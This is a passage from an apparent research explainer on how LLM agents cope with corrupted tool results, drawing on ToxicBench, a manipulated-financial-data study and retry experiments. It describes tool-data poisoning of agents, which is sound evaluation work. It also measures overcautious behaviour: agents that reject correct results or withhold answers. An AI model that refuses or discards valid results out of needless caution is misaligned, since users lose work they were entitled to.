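where $c$ is the chance that the model checks, $a$ is the chance that the check reaches correct evidence, and $u$ is the chance that the model then uses it. In this experiment the researchers forced the check, so $c$ was 1. They set $a$ to 1 or 0 for the fresh result, and $u$ turned out to be close to 1. A prompt can raise $c$, and perhaps $u$, but if $a$ is zero the model can check as often as it likes without recovering.

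The model's choice of check also affects $a$. In the corrupted condition, the raw rows and other calculations were still correct, so an agent could have caught a wrong average by asking for the sum and the count. In all 48 reviews, the agent accepted the fresh result instead. When the fresh result was correct and therefore contradicted the earlier one, agents ran another calculation in 10 of the 48 reviews. Agents may look further when they see two results disagree, but treat two matching errors as confirmation.

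In another test, Tao and Yin corrupted later results too, with a probability between 25% and 100%. At 100%, no agent adopted a wrong answer without checking, but some did so after a check, in 3% to 38% of the affected runs, depending on the method and the kind of task. Agents that adopted a wrong answer after a check mostly lacked correct evidence rather than ignoring it. Across all the probabilities, this happened 101 times, and in 78 of those cases every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence. The other 23 cases each included at least one uncorrupted check, but the scoring program could find the right answer in what the check returned in only one of them.

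The quality of a check therefore matters more than the number of checks. Tao and Yin distinguish between producing a new result, producing it by a new route, and using a different source. Every check in ToxicBench goes back to the same table, which works because the table is always right. If the table had the wrong revenue for Store B, recalculating from its rows would confirm the error, and someone would need the bank statements to find it.

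Checking tool results may not be enough when agents give financial advice. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026), by Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, tested agents that recommend investments from manipulated tool data. According to Tao and Yin, it found that the agents' recommendations did not necessarily improve when they verified their own work or detected the contamination. An agent that suspects a price is wrong still needs the correct price to give good advice.

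ToxicBench is limited because its errors are planted and its main tables have at most 12 rows, which makes rereading the data unusually easy. An audit also flagged 204 of 3,319 recorded corruptions because the program had changed the wrong number. The retry's advantage over a single pass was about the same without the eight tasks with this kind of error.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of retrying is the extra time. A plain retry took 19 seconds longer than a single pass and raised the success rate by 11 percentage points when tool results were corrupted. If a tool returned corrupted results on one task in 100, retrying every task would correct about one answer in 900 and add nearly five hours of running time across those 900 tasks. That may be reasonable for tax returns but not for casual questions.

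Caution can also lead a model to reject correct results. Suppose a share $e$ of a tool's results is false, an instruction lowers adoption of false results by $g$ points, and it lowers accuracy with correct results by $l$ points. Even if every avoided error becomes a right answer, the instruction pays only when

$$e \cdot g > (1-e)\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad e > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For Compare in the search test, $g$ is 5.3 and $l$ is 3.3, so more than 38% of the search results would have to be false. For Verify, $g$ is 4.0 and $l$ is 0.1, so the threshold is about 2%. The estimate for Verify is uncertain because its true loss of accuracy could be as high as 0.9 points, which would raise the threshold to 18%.

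The average drop in accuracy under Compare comes almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were correct. None of the other five models lost more than a point. When the planted results were false, the false answer reached Qwen3-30B in only 204 of 418 runs under Compare, against 381 under Verify. The model may often have skipped the search and answered from memory, although the figures don't prove this. Testing an instruction only with broken tools would miss this kind of drop in accuracy with working ones.

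False alarms need the same kind of test. In the calculator experiment, models that reasoned step by step made most of their wrong decisions by rejecting correct results, often because they miscopied the equation while checking it. Kraishan's instruction didn't increase false alarms, but it didn't improve detection either.

Withholding an answer can reduce task completion even more. Tao and Yin tested an agent that gave no answer when two passes disagreed. On 20 numerical tasks, it never adopted a corrupted result without noticing or checking, but it completed only 35% of the tasks with corruption and 65% without it. An agent that recalculated on about half of the tasks, chosen regardless of content, completed 80% with corruption and 95% without it.
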